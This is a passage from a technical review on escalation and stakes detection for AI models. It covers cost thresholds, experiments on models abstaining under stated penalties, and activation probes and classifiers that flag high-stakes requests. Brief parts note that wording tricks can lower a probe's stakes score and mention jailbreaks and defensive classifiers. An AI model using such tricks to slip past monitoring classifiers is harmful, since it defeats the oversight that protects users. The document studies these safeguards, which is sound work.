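The floor sends many inputs to the stronger system that the student would have handled correctly. Suppose 1,000 of every million inputs have L = 100,000 and the student's true error rate on them is one in a million. Escalating all 1,000 costs 1,000 and avoids an expected loss of only 100. But if the student's true error rate on one of them is 1%, the avoided loss rises to about 1,100, which is more than the cost of escalating.

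Escalation is less worthwhile where high stakes are routine. A student that administers hospital databases might have to escalate half its work, leaving little reason to use it. Abbas and colleagues observe that sending most requests to people may be safe but economically pointless. They also warn that reviewers have limited attention and tend to over-rely on automated suggestions. A reviewer who has approved a thousand harmless deletions may check the next one less carefully, which raises q just when the system depends on it being low.

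### Losses without an upper limit

As L grows without limit, the threshold 1 − c/L approaches 100%, and the student escalates every input on which the stronger system is even slightly more reliable, whatever the cost of escalation. This includes even the chess question if the student has file access while answering it and someone treats the loss of a drive as unbounded.

Removing file access settles the chess question. For harms that remain possible but have no defensible value of L, Abbas and colleagues would leave L out of the calculation and set a maximum probability of harm. The system must stay below that maximum before anyone compares its costs and benefits.

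Suppose the clinic allows a one in ten million chance per request of destroying irreplaceable records. If one request in 10,000 is a deletion that could destroy them, and no other request can, the system may get at most one in 1,000 of those deletions wrong. The chess questions can stay with the student, and the clinic has a specific error rate to test for. Choosing the risk limit is still a value judgment, and Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator should not set it alone because the operator benefits from a loose one.

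The limit applies to the whole system, so escalation doesn't help if the stronger system would also exceed it. In that case, the administrator's request can wait until someone has found or made another copy, though waiting can do harm in an emergency.

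## Whether models grow more cautious when told errors are costly

An operator who knows how serious an error would be could tell the student in the prompt, for example by stating that a wrong answer loses 100 points. The student would then escalate unless it was at least 99% sure. If that worked, the student could apply the rule pL > c by itself. Most experiments on this let a model abstain rather than escalate.

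### Penalties in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and stated the scoring rule with each question. The penalty for a wrong answer, λ, went as high as 100. The models also had to give a numerical confidence. The prompt didn't include the threshold λ/(1+λ), so each model had to work out how confident it needed to be to answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is very hard even for experts; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

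Abstention rates, accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. Almost nothing changed when a second version of the prompt told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough.

Wang and colleagues measure policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model answers when its stated confidence is above the threshold for the given penalty and abstains when it is below. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence should answer when the penalty is λ = 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, but abstain when λ = 10, which sets it at 91%. On GPQA Diamond, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 68%, and its policy consistency was only 0.5% because it answered nearly every question on which its confidence was below the threshold.

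A high score on this measure can also come from overconfidence, because a model that always reports full confidence is perfectly consistent if it answers every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent on 62% of questions at high penalties, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini. But Gemini's stated confidence averaged 85% and was off from its actual accuracy by about 73 percentage points.

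*Honesty over Accuracy* describes a similar test of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The penalties for errors were 1, 5, 25 and 100, and the models were prompted to give the answer with the highest expected reward. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the models never abstained at any penalty, across about 70,000 responses in total. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question on average, whereas abstaining on every question would score zero.

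Some models did abstain more often on GPQA, where the questions are harder, when wrong answers carried a penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are small, given that a penalty of 100 means a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident, and the 11 models' accuracies on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74%.

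A model's written reasoning sometimes contains the right decision even when its final answer doesn't follow it. On an ambiguous question about two salaries, with a penalty of 5 for errors, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know" but then gave a figure, which was wrong.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model's stated confidence is usable but doesn't guide its choice to answer or abstain, a few lines of code can make that choice instead. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping each answer only when the stated confidence reached the threshold. They report the average points per question divided by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores close to −1.

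On Humanity's Last Exam, the outside rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score over penalties of 10 or more from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models scored higher with the rule. Their stated confidence therefore seems to contain information that they did not use in their own decisions.

Even with this gain, all ten models scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. On a test this hard, almost anything that makes a model answer less often will raise its score, so it's easy to read too much into the improvement. The rule can also lower scores when a model is underconfident. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was right far more often than its average stated confidence of 81% implied, and the rule lowered its score over all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425.

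A designer can try to correct the confidence first. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests this with small open models on short trivia questions. It takes the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, then adjusts that probability using questions with known answers. Answering only when the adjusted probability met a required confidence of 50% worked clearly better than leaving the decision to the models, provided the adjustment was based on the same kinds of question as the test. When the adjustment was based on the TriviaQA collection and the test questions came from PopQA, the same rule at 75% did worse than always abstaining. This is a problem for high-stakes inputs, because an operator will have thousands of labelled examples of ordinary requests but very few of deletions like "backup_old".

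### Training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then never scores worse than "I don't know", so the resulting models unsurprisingly guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses the scoring rule itself (+1, 0 or −λ) as the reward, a method it calls Reinforced Hesitation. In one experiment, the researchers trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, on the harder problems in MATH, a competition maths collection.

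| Training penalty λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halves the wrong answers and reduces correct ones by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 percentage points of wrong answers but also 19 points of correct ones. That is still worthwhile if an error really loses 10 points, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would then score about 35 points per hundred questions, compared with about 30 for the model trained with a penalty of 5 and about −26 for the model trained without one. These figures are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers used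 the same 2,538 problems to choose which version of each model to report.

Larger penalties can make training fail. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training, but this rate later fell to about 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything, plausibly because a model that always abstains earns exactly 0 on every attempt, so training has no successes to reinforce.

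A penalty of 20 makes an error 21 times as bad as an abstention. In the clinic records example, an error is 100,000 times as bad as an escalation. These experiments give no evidence that raising λ alone would produce a useful student at that ratio.

Even when the training works, each of the five MATH models applies one level of caution to every question. Adjusting caution to each request would therefore mean choosing between the models, which would already require knowing the stakes.

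A single model that takes λ from the prompt would avoid this, at least where an operator can supply the number. The researchers trained one by drawing λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it with each problem. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

They also trained a model with a constant penalty of 3.6, which is the average of the five values, and it did slightly better than the one that was told λ. The reward function helps to explain why. If a model ignores the stated λ, its average reward is

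(share correct) − 3.6 × (share wrong),

which is exactly what the constant-penalty model maximizes. Ignoring the number is therefore a fairly good policy, and the training seems to have stopped close to it.

Direct training did have one advantage over an outside threshold. The researchers compared their MATH models with one trained to report accurate confidence, using code to discard its answers when that confidence fell below the threshold. With an error penalty of λ = 10, the confidence model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained at that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Many of the confidence model's right answers fell just short of the required 91% confidence, so the code discarded them. With no penalty, there was almost no difference between the two methods.

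### Stated costs when the accuracy is supplied

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models act on their own predictions or escalate to a person. Eight models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model decided in a separate turn whether to act on it or escalate. Each scenario included an accuracy figure (for instance, 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved), so the model did not have to estimate its chance of being right.

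At first, the prompt included no information about costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and used it to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy.

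The formula 1 − c/L implies that GPT-5-mini behaved as though an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as though it were about eleven times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. An operator who switches to a newer model could change which deletions reach a person, even if the prompt stays the same.

The next prompts specified that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct under that threshold.

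| Prompt and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone, but together they added almost 17 percentage points. GPT-5-mini gained from each, perhaps because its lowest setting still includes some reasoning. But these prompts used only one cost ratio, so a model that became more cautious at any mention of costs could score well even if it responded the same way to ratios of 4 and 400.

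Fine-tuning came closer to solving the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy from the prompt, convert it to an error rate and multiply by the cost ratio. If the result is above 1, the model escalates. An accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 4 give 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model acts, but a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it escalates. The trained model made 98.3% to 100% of its decisions correctly on each of the four kinds of task, including the film task, which was not in its training data. The test used the same six cost ratios as the training, from 2 to 50.

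When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model followed the same steps but used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because the invented number often didn't change the decision. With a ratio of 2, acting is correct for any accuracy in that range, and with a ratio of 50, escalating is. With a ratio of 4, where the accuracy does matter, only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct.

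So the model had learned the multiplication but had no good estimate of p to use in it. A student that handles ordinary requests has the same problem with every request.

### More abstention without more attention to the threshold

A model may abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, and an experimenter can easily mistake this for a response to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates these two effects. Its prompts directly state how confident the model must be to answer, and abstaining earns more points when the required confidence is higher. The main tests use 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

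With a required confidence of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter requirement should increase abstention. On about 40% of questions, one model abstained at some lower requirement but answered at a higher one.

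Small changes in wording affected abstention far more than the required percentage did. With the requirement fixed at 75%, the abstention rate was 35% under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another.

Another test checked whether the models would follow the rule if given their chances of being right. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, and the model had to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did noticeably better when given the probability, but when they had to answer the questions themselves, raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained.

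Training helped a little. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, trained on examples with requirements of 50% and 90%, answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four requirements answered less often as the requirement rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding a request before the question to keep the reply to a few words raised the answer rate at 75% to 93%. Users often make such requests, so a model with this weakness would lose its caution for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

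### Why some studies find a response

Other studies, several of them summarized in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, have found models that do respond to stated stakes. Kalai and colleagues, who proposed that paper's scoring rule, found that four frontier models abstained more as the required confidence rose, though at 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by always abstaining. Wu and colleagues found that frontier models refused more questions as penalties grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their scores. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In the I-CALM study, the reward for abstaining had far more influence than the penalty for an error.

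Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a response. GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 21% on GPQA shows some sensitivity to penalties but is still far from what a penalty of 100 warrants. Researchers who agree on the data could therefore disagree about whether to report the result as a success or a failure.

The difficulty of the questions also matters, since the same GPT-4o never abstained on MedQA. The choice of models matters as well, because the detailed results on stated thresholds come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the 11 models that almost never abstained on GSM8K and MedQA.

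It looks as though many models can weigh their confidence against the penalty for an error when that is their task, but mostly don't do so while answering a question. Wu and colleagues got better choices when they posed the decision alone or split it into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju put the decision in a separate turn and supplied the accuracy, and their models improved most when they were also allowed to reason. The small open models followed the threshold best when they had no question to answer. This explanation is only a guess, since nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in the same models. None of the four sets of experiments described here in detail included GPT-6 or other models of its generation.

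It is still safer for an operator to keep the comparison and its floor on the error probability in ordinary code. The code also needs a value for L, which none of these methods provides.

### Stakes that nobody states

In all of these experiments, the prompt states the stakes. If a prompt deducts 100 points for a wrong answer to a school maths problem, the model can read the stakes from the penalty, even though nothing in the problem itself is dangerous. The administrator's request to delete "backup_old" states no penalty, so the model has to infer the stakes.

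Responding to stated penalties and recognizing high stakes from the request alone could be quite separate abilities. A model that adjusts perfectly to stated penalties might still treat deleting possible medical records as routine, because nobody told it that an error would be serious. Another model might ignore scoring penalties on a test but stop before the same deletion because its training data contained many stories of lost backups. Low sensitivity to stated penalties is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can recognize high stakes from the request alone. Testing that ability requires prompts that don't mention the consequences of an error.

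## How well cheap classifiers recognize stakes

If a model noticed high stakes by itself, it would probably think longer before answering. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Are Equal* on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source software projects. They graded each bug by how much harm a wrong fix would do once in use, from a cosmetic fault to silent data corruption. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoning length had no relation to the grade. On a sample of 171 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about 20% longer on the most serious grade than on the least serious, and OpenAI's o4-mini about 31% longer, but the rank correlations between length and grade were only 0.20 and 0.24. Two other models hit their length limits too often for the comparison to show much.

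A student may therefore process a dangerous request no more carefully than a trivial one. A designer can put a separate stakes classifier in front of the student. The classifier has to examine every input, so it must use much less compute than the stronger system, and preferably much less than the student.

### A probe trained on invented conversations

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input as the model runs normally. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, for example because the user wants medical or investment advice.

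The researchers had no large collection of such conversations, so they had GPT-4o write one. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on a few telltale words. They then had it start by inventing pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in its composting project. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a message that someone might send to an assistant, keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as it could. The messages varied in tone, length and style, and about 40% were in French, German or Hindi.

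GPT-4o also graded each message's stakes, and its own confidence in that grade, from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded every message with a stakes grade between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages that contained the most revealing words, such as "crisis" and "minor", which left about 8,000 messages. Wording is still a strong clue, since a classifier that only counts words labels 88.9% of the data correctly.

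### How the attention probe works

The best design on their development data was an attention probe. Let A be the table of activations for one conversation, with a row for each token and 8,192 columns. The probe consists of two lists of 8,192 learned numbers, α and β, and computes

f(A) = softmax(Aα)ᵀ Aβ.

The product Aβ gives each token a concept score, which is higher for tokens that suggest a high-stakes situation. The product Aα gives each token an attention score, and softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. So f(A) is a weighted average of the concept scores. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts f(A) into a number between 0 and 1.

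In an invented message of two tokens, "delete" has a concept score of 2 and "old" has a concept score of −3. If their attention scores are 1 and 2, "old" gets 73% of the weight, the average is about −1.66 and the output is 0.16. If the attention scores are swapped, the average is about 0.66 and the output is 0.66. The concept scores are the same in both cases, so the output changes only because a different word gets more attention.

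Simpler probes did worse when they used only the last token or only the token with the highest score. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole conversation. Probes that took a plain average over all the tokens did nearly as well as the attention probe.

### Results on real conversations

The training messages were synthetic. Five of the six test sets came from existing collections of human text, and the sixth, ToolACE, contains synthetic conversations with tool-using assistants. GPT-4o graded these examples too. McKenzie and colleagues again dropped the ambiguous ones, then balanced each set so that half its examples were high-stakes. The last two columns of the table come from a manual check of 20 examples per set.

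| Test set | Contents | Examples | Two reviewers agree | Reviewer agrees with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with an assistant, many about harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |
| ToolACE | Assistants that call software tools | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
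| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 85% | 92% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% | 84% |

The attention probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at layer 31 of 80. Its mean AUROC over the six sets was 0.916, which means that, on average, it scored a randomly chosen high-stakes example above a randomly chosen low-stakes one about 92% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

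McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe with language models used as classifiers. They retrained some of these models on the synthetic messages, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a stakes score. They prompted others and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The probe beat the models with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better than the probe, although the paper contains two different averages for Llama, 0.929 and 0.970.

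A classifier with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss many high-stakes inputs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes examples, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model baseline caught 55%.

Examples from the deployment setting help the probe a lot. Adding 32 of them improved it, and with more, it outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. But half of those examples were high-stakes. If one request in 10,000 is high-stakes, an operator would have to review about 160,000 requests to find 16 high-stakes ones.

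The operator may not need training examples from every kind of conversation. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained high-stakes probes on one kind, such as dialogues between doctors and patients, and tested them on the others. With real conversations, the median AUROC was 0.87. Probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instructions reached only 0.59 in the same test. The signals that probes use to detect high stakes seem fairly similar across quite different conversations, at least among the four kinds Checkervarty tried.

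### What the labels measure

GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and the paper's other main contributors therefore graded a sample by hand. Overall, two reviewers agreed on whether an example was high-stakes 78% of the time, and a reviewer agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On the Aya prompts, where cultural background often matters, two reviewers agreed only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. With so few examples, the 58% could be off by about 20 percentage points.

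People disagreed this often on examples that GPT-4o had graded as clear. Real traffic also includes cases that would be graded 4 to 7, which the published false alarm rate doesn't cover. The labels on the remaining examples are also unsettled. Checkervarty reports that when a language model rechecked contested ToolACE examples, it rejected about a fifth of their labels.

These labels also measure something different from the stakes of an input, defined as the difference between the best and worst response. The labelling prompt had GPT-4o judge whether the situation was high-stakes, not how much depended on the assistant's reply. In the medical reports, as Checkervarty describes them, the stakes are the risk of the procedure itself. A report on heart surgery therefore counts as high-stakes even if the assistant only has to choose a file name for it, which causes unnecessary escalations. The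 opposite error is worse, because a calm request in a powerful deployment can get a low grade even though a wrong response would be disastrous.

### A cheap classifier on an expensive representation

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about a millionth of the computation used by the language models it matches. By their formulas, an 8-billion-parameter Llama needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the attention probe needs about 16,000. The probe's figure covers only its own operations and assumes that Llama-3.3-70B has already processed the conversation to answer the user.

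When a small student model answers the user, the practical choice is to probe the student itself. Running Llama-3.3-70B on every input just to supply activations would take about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as running an 8-billion-parameter student. An engineer could stop at layer 31, since the probe doesn't use later layers, but that would still take more than three times as much computation as running the student.

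Evidence is mixed on how much performance probes lose on smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues found a modest drop when they trained attention probes on smaller models. The mean AUROC was 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.916 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also probed Llama-3.1-8B and got a much worse result. Their attention probe reached 0.996 on synthetic messages like those in its training data but only 0.755 on the Anthropic chats, where the larger model's probe scored about 0.95. On those chats, their probe wrongly ranked about one in four pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, compared with one in twenty for the larger model's probe.

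Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely reason, but it probably isn't the only one. If McKenzie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter probe had also scored 0.755 on the Anthropic chats, it would have needed to average about 0.91, as good as the 70-billion-parameter probe, on the other five sets to reach its overall mean. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training messages, ran the model at reduced numerical precision and left out the formatting tokens that separate the turns of a chat. An operator can't assume that the milder figure will hold after small changes like these.

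Checkervarty also found that scores were lower for smaller models, in tests on models with 27, 12, 8 and 1 billion parameters. On all four, a high-stakes probe trained on 110 synthetic conversations scored within 0.04 of one trained on 590, so generating a few hundred more conversations would probably not be enough for a small student to catch up.

Distillation could make a model worse at recognizing stakes. A student trained only to reproduce the stronger system's replies gets little training signal about whether a file is precious if that rarely changes the reply. A designer could have the stronger system grade the stakes of each training input and train the student to predict those grades too. None of these studies tests that approach, and they all probe general-purpose models, not students distilled for a particular job.

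### Reading the stakes from the text

A small language model can also grade the stakes directly from the request. He et al. gave Qwen2.5-7B only the text of each bug report, with any file names it mentioned, and asked it to rate the severity of a wrong fix as low, medium or high. Unlike McKenzie et al.'s label, this rating measures how serious an error would be.

The reference grades came from a model that also saw the correct fix. Of the 44 bugs with a high reference grade, Qwen rated 39 high and 5 medium. It also rated 45 of the other 256 bugs high, a false alarm rate of about 18%. In five other collections of software, database, finance and maths problems, it missed some high-stakes tasks, but across all six collections it rated none of the 110 top-grade tasks low.

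These results look better than the probe's, but the reference grades came from the same Qwen model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the 300 bug reports instead, it caught only 23 of the 44. Claude is the stronger model, so it probably understood the reports and used a different threshold. On 75 of the bugs, Qwen's ratings agreed moderately with those of three human graders. A more independent check comes from the software's maintainers, who sometimes copy important fixes into older releases. They did this for 8% of the bugs with low reference grades, 21% of those with medium grades and 42% of those with high ones.

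The study also shows that a measure of difficulty can't replace a measure of stakes, because the correlation between the two was close to zero whether Qwen, a simple set of rules or the human graders assigned the stakes. He and colleagues then used the recorded results of 16 automated bug-fixing systems, with the four weakest as a cheap tier and the four strongest as an expensive tier that received 25% of the bugs. The table shows how often each way of choosing that 25% led to a correct fix.

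| Bugs sent to the expensive tier | High-stakes bugs fixed | All bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Hardest, judged from the report | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Hardest, judged from actual results | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest stakes, as rated by Qwen | 51.1% | 18.4% |

Escalating the bugs that were actually hardest worked worse than choosing at random, because the expensive systems could not fix those bugs either. Choosing by stakes fixed many more high-stakes bugs, though not more bugs overall. The evaluation relied on Qwen's reference grades, but He and colleagues found the same advantage with other graders.

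### One hundred high-stakes inputs in a million

Half of McKenzie and colleagues' test examples were high-stakes, but most assistants rarely receive high-stakes requests. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are high-stakes. At the 1% false alarm rate, the probe would catch 43 of them, miss 57, and raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 inputs.

Only about one alarm in 234 is real. On a balanced test set, about 98% of alarms at the same threshold would be real. The probe is just as accurate in both cases, but here there are 9,999 times as many low-stakes inputs as high-stakes ones, so even a small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers all the high-stakes inputs the probe catches.

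If each alarm blocked the user's request, nearly 10,000 people would lose a service to stop 43 dangerous requests. McKenzie and colleagues say that neither their probes nor most of the baselines could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users. If each alarm instead sent the request to a stronger system, people with harmless requests would wait longer but still get an answer, probably a better one. The operator would pay for 10,042 extra calls, about 1% of its traffic.

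Whether the gate is worth using depends on how often the student errs on high-stakes inputs. With an escalation cost of 1 and an error cost of 100,000, as for the clinic's records, the alarms cost 10,042 in total. Assuming the stronger system gets every high-stakes input right, catching 43 of them avoids an expected loss of 43,000 if the student would get 1% wrong. If the student would get only 0.1% wrong, the avoided loss is 4,300, which is less than the cost of the alarms. The two are equal at a student error rate of about 0.23%.

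The 57 misses are a bigger problem than the false alarms. At a student error rate of 1%, they leave an expected loss of 57,000, compared with 100,000 without a gate. A looser threshold would catch more high-stakes inputs, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false alarm rates of 20% to 40% might be acceptable in an initial filter. At 20%, there would be about 200,000 false alarms. Even if the probe then caught all 100 high-stakes inputs, each of the 57 additional catches would require about 3,300 more escalations, which is worthwhile only if the student gets more than about 3.3% of those inputs wrong. A looser threshold makes more sense if the alarms first go to a medium-sized classifier that passes only some of them to the stronger system.

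### Confident misses

McKenzie and colleagues did build a system with a second classifier, but it still lets confident mistakes go unchecked, which is the problem a stakes classifier is supposed to solve. They ranked all the inputs by probe score, sent those nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Inputs with very high or very low scores kept the probe's score alone. A high score raises an alarm, so a person or another system can check the input again, but nothing rechecks an input with a low score. If the probe is confident and wrong that the deletion is low-stakes, nothing catches the student's confident mistake about it.

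On the test sets, the design gave better rankings than either method alone for the same computation, with most of the language models McKenzie and colleagues tried. In a balanced set, the median lies roughly where high-stakes and low-stakes scores meet, so the inputs near it are the doubtful ones. But in the example with 100 high-stakes inputs in a million, the median input is an ordinary harmless request. Sending the middle 10% to the second stage would mean 100,000 checks, nearly all on requests that were not in doubt. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this arrangement for a real deployment, where a high-stakes classification should itself trigger further processing. That is a better use of the second stage, but it also leaves the low scores unchecked.

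The probe also tends to underestimate stakes, with scores mostly lower than GPT-4o's labels warranted. This is partly because of wording. Jokes, ethical vocabulary, a harmless opening and words like "minor" can all lower the score of a message that contains a serious request. Wording can also raise the score. In one handwritten test message, a person had used the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether that was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but as low-stakes without the word "emergency". That false alarm would cause one unnecessary escalation, while a low score for a dangerous request may lead to the clinic losing its records.

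People who want a low score can exploit these weaknesses, which calls for adversarial training. The administrator isn't trying to get a low score, but the request to delete "backup_old" could get one anyway, because it is short and polite and "old" suggests that nobody needs the folder any more.

Other misses happen because the text doesn't show the stakes, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute many of the misses on ToolACE to this. Looking up a share price is usually routine, but it becomes high-stakes when the assistant supplies live trading data to a financial company. He and colleagues found that giving their classifier a different description of the deployment changed which bugs it sent to the expensive tier. To catch these cases, the classifier also needs information about what the assistant can do and who depends on it.

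An operator can supply some of that in code. For example, a rule could treat every permanent deletion as high-stakes whatever the probe's score, just as a floor on the error rate overrides the student's confidence. The stakes may also become clear only after work has begun. Abbas and colleagues argue that escalation should remain possible after the cheap model has started its response, because a search may fail or the evidence may conflict. If the student lists the contents of "backup_old" before deleting it and finds patients' names, the classifier can run again on that list.

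Checking random inputs that raised no alarm could also find misses, but slowly. With 57 misses among 989,958 such inputs, a random sample of 10,000 would contain a miss less than half the time.

### Misses that coincide with the student's errors

The classifier's misses do harm only on inputs that the student gets wrong, and its overall miss rate can be a very poor guide to how often it misses those inputs.

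Suppose that, out of 100 high-stakes inputs, the student gets one wrong and the classifier misses one. The student is then 99% accurate on these inputs, and the classifier catches 99% of them. If the two failures are independent, they have a one in 100 chance of falling on the same input, so the expected number of uncaught errors is 0.01. If they always fall on the same input, one error goes uncaught, the same number as without the classifier.

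The expected number of uncaught errors is the number of student errors multiplied by the classifier's miss rate on those errors. For the probe with a 57% overall miss rate, that is 0.57 uncaught errors per student error if its failures are independent of the student's. If the probe misses every error the student makes, the figure rises to 1, which is less than double. The same overlap can multiply uncaught errors by 100 when the classifier's overall miss rate is 1%. So the lower a classifier's overall miss rate, the more its value depends on failing on different inputs from the student.

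A probe on the student's own activations seems especially likely to fail on the same inputs as the student. If those activations represent "backup_old" as clutter, they can lead to both the deletion and the low stakes score. A separate language model might do better. When McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with other classifiers, the combination often beat both, even when the other classifier was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two stakes classifiers made different mistakes. But neither McKenzie and colleagues nor He and colleagues report how much a classifier's mistakes overlap with the student's. Measuring that would take many high-stakes student errors, and in this example there is one in every million inputs.

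AUROC doesn't show the overlap. *False Floors* (2026) points out that when a router gives each request to the model with the lowest predicted harm, the harm it adds depends on whether the predictions for different models are on the same scale and whether their errors are correlated. AUROC doesn't show these either.

The stronger system can also miss what the weaker one misses, as it may with "backup_old" if it sees only the folder's name. Wang and colleagues point out in *Signed Rescue Routing* that predicting the weaker model's errors more accurately does not solve this, because the router then sends the stronger model the inputs on which it helps least. A classifier that looks up how many copies of the folder exist is more likely to avoid the shared error than a larger one that sees only the name.

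### Routing in deployed products

AI developers have built two-stage classifiers of this kind for real products, but mainly to stop people from misusing a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes defences for Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. In one version, the system uses an activation probe's score to choose which exchanges to send to a second classifier, then averages the two scores. The researchers set every system they compared to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. That is a tenth of the false alarm rate in the base-rate example, and a lower rate is expected when an alarm means a refusal.

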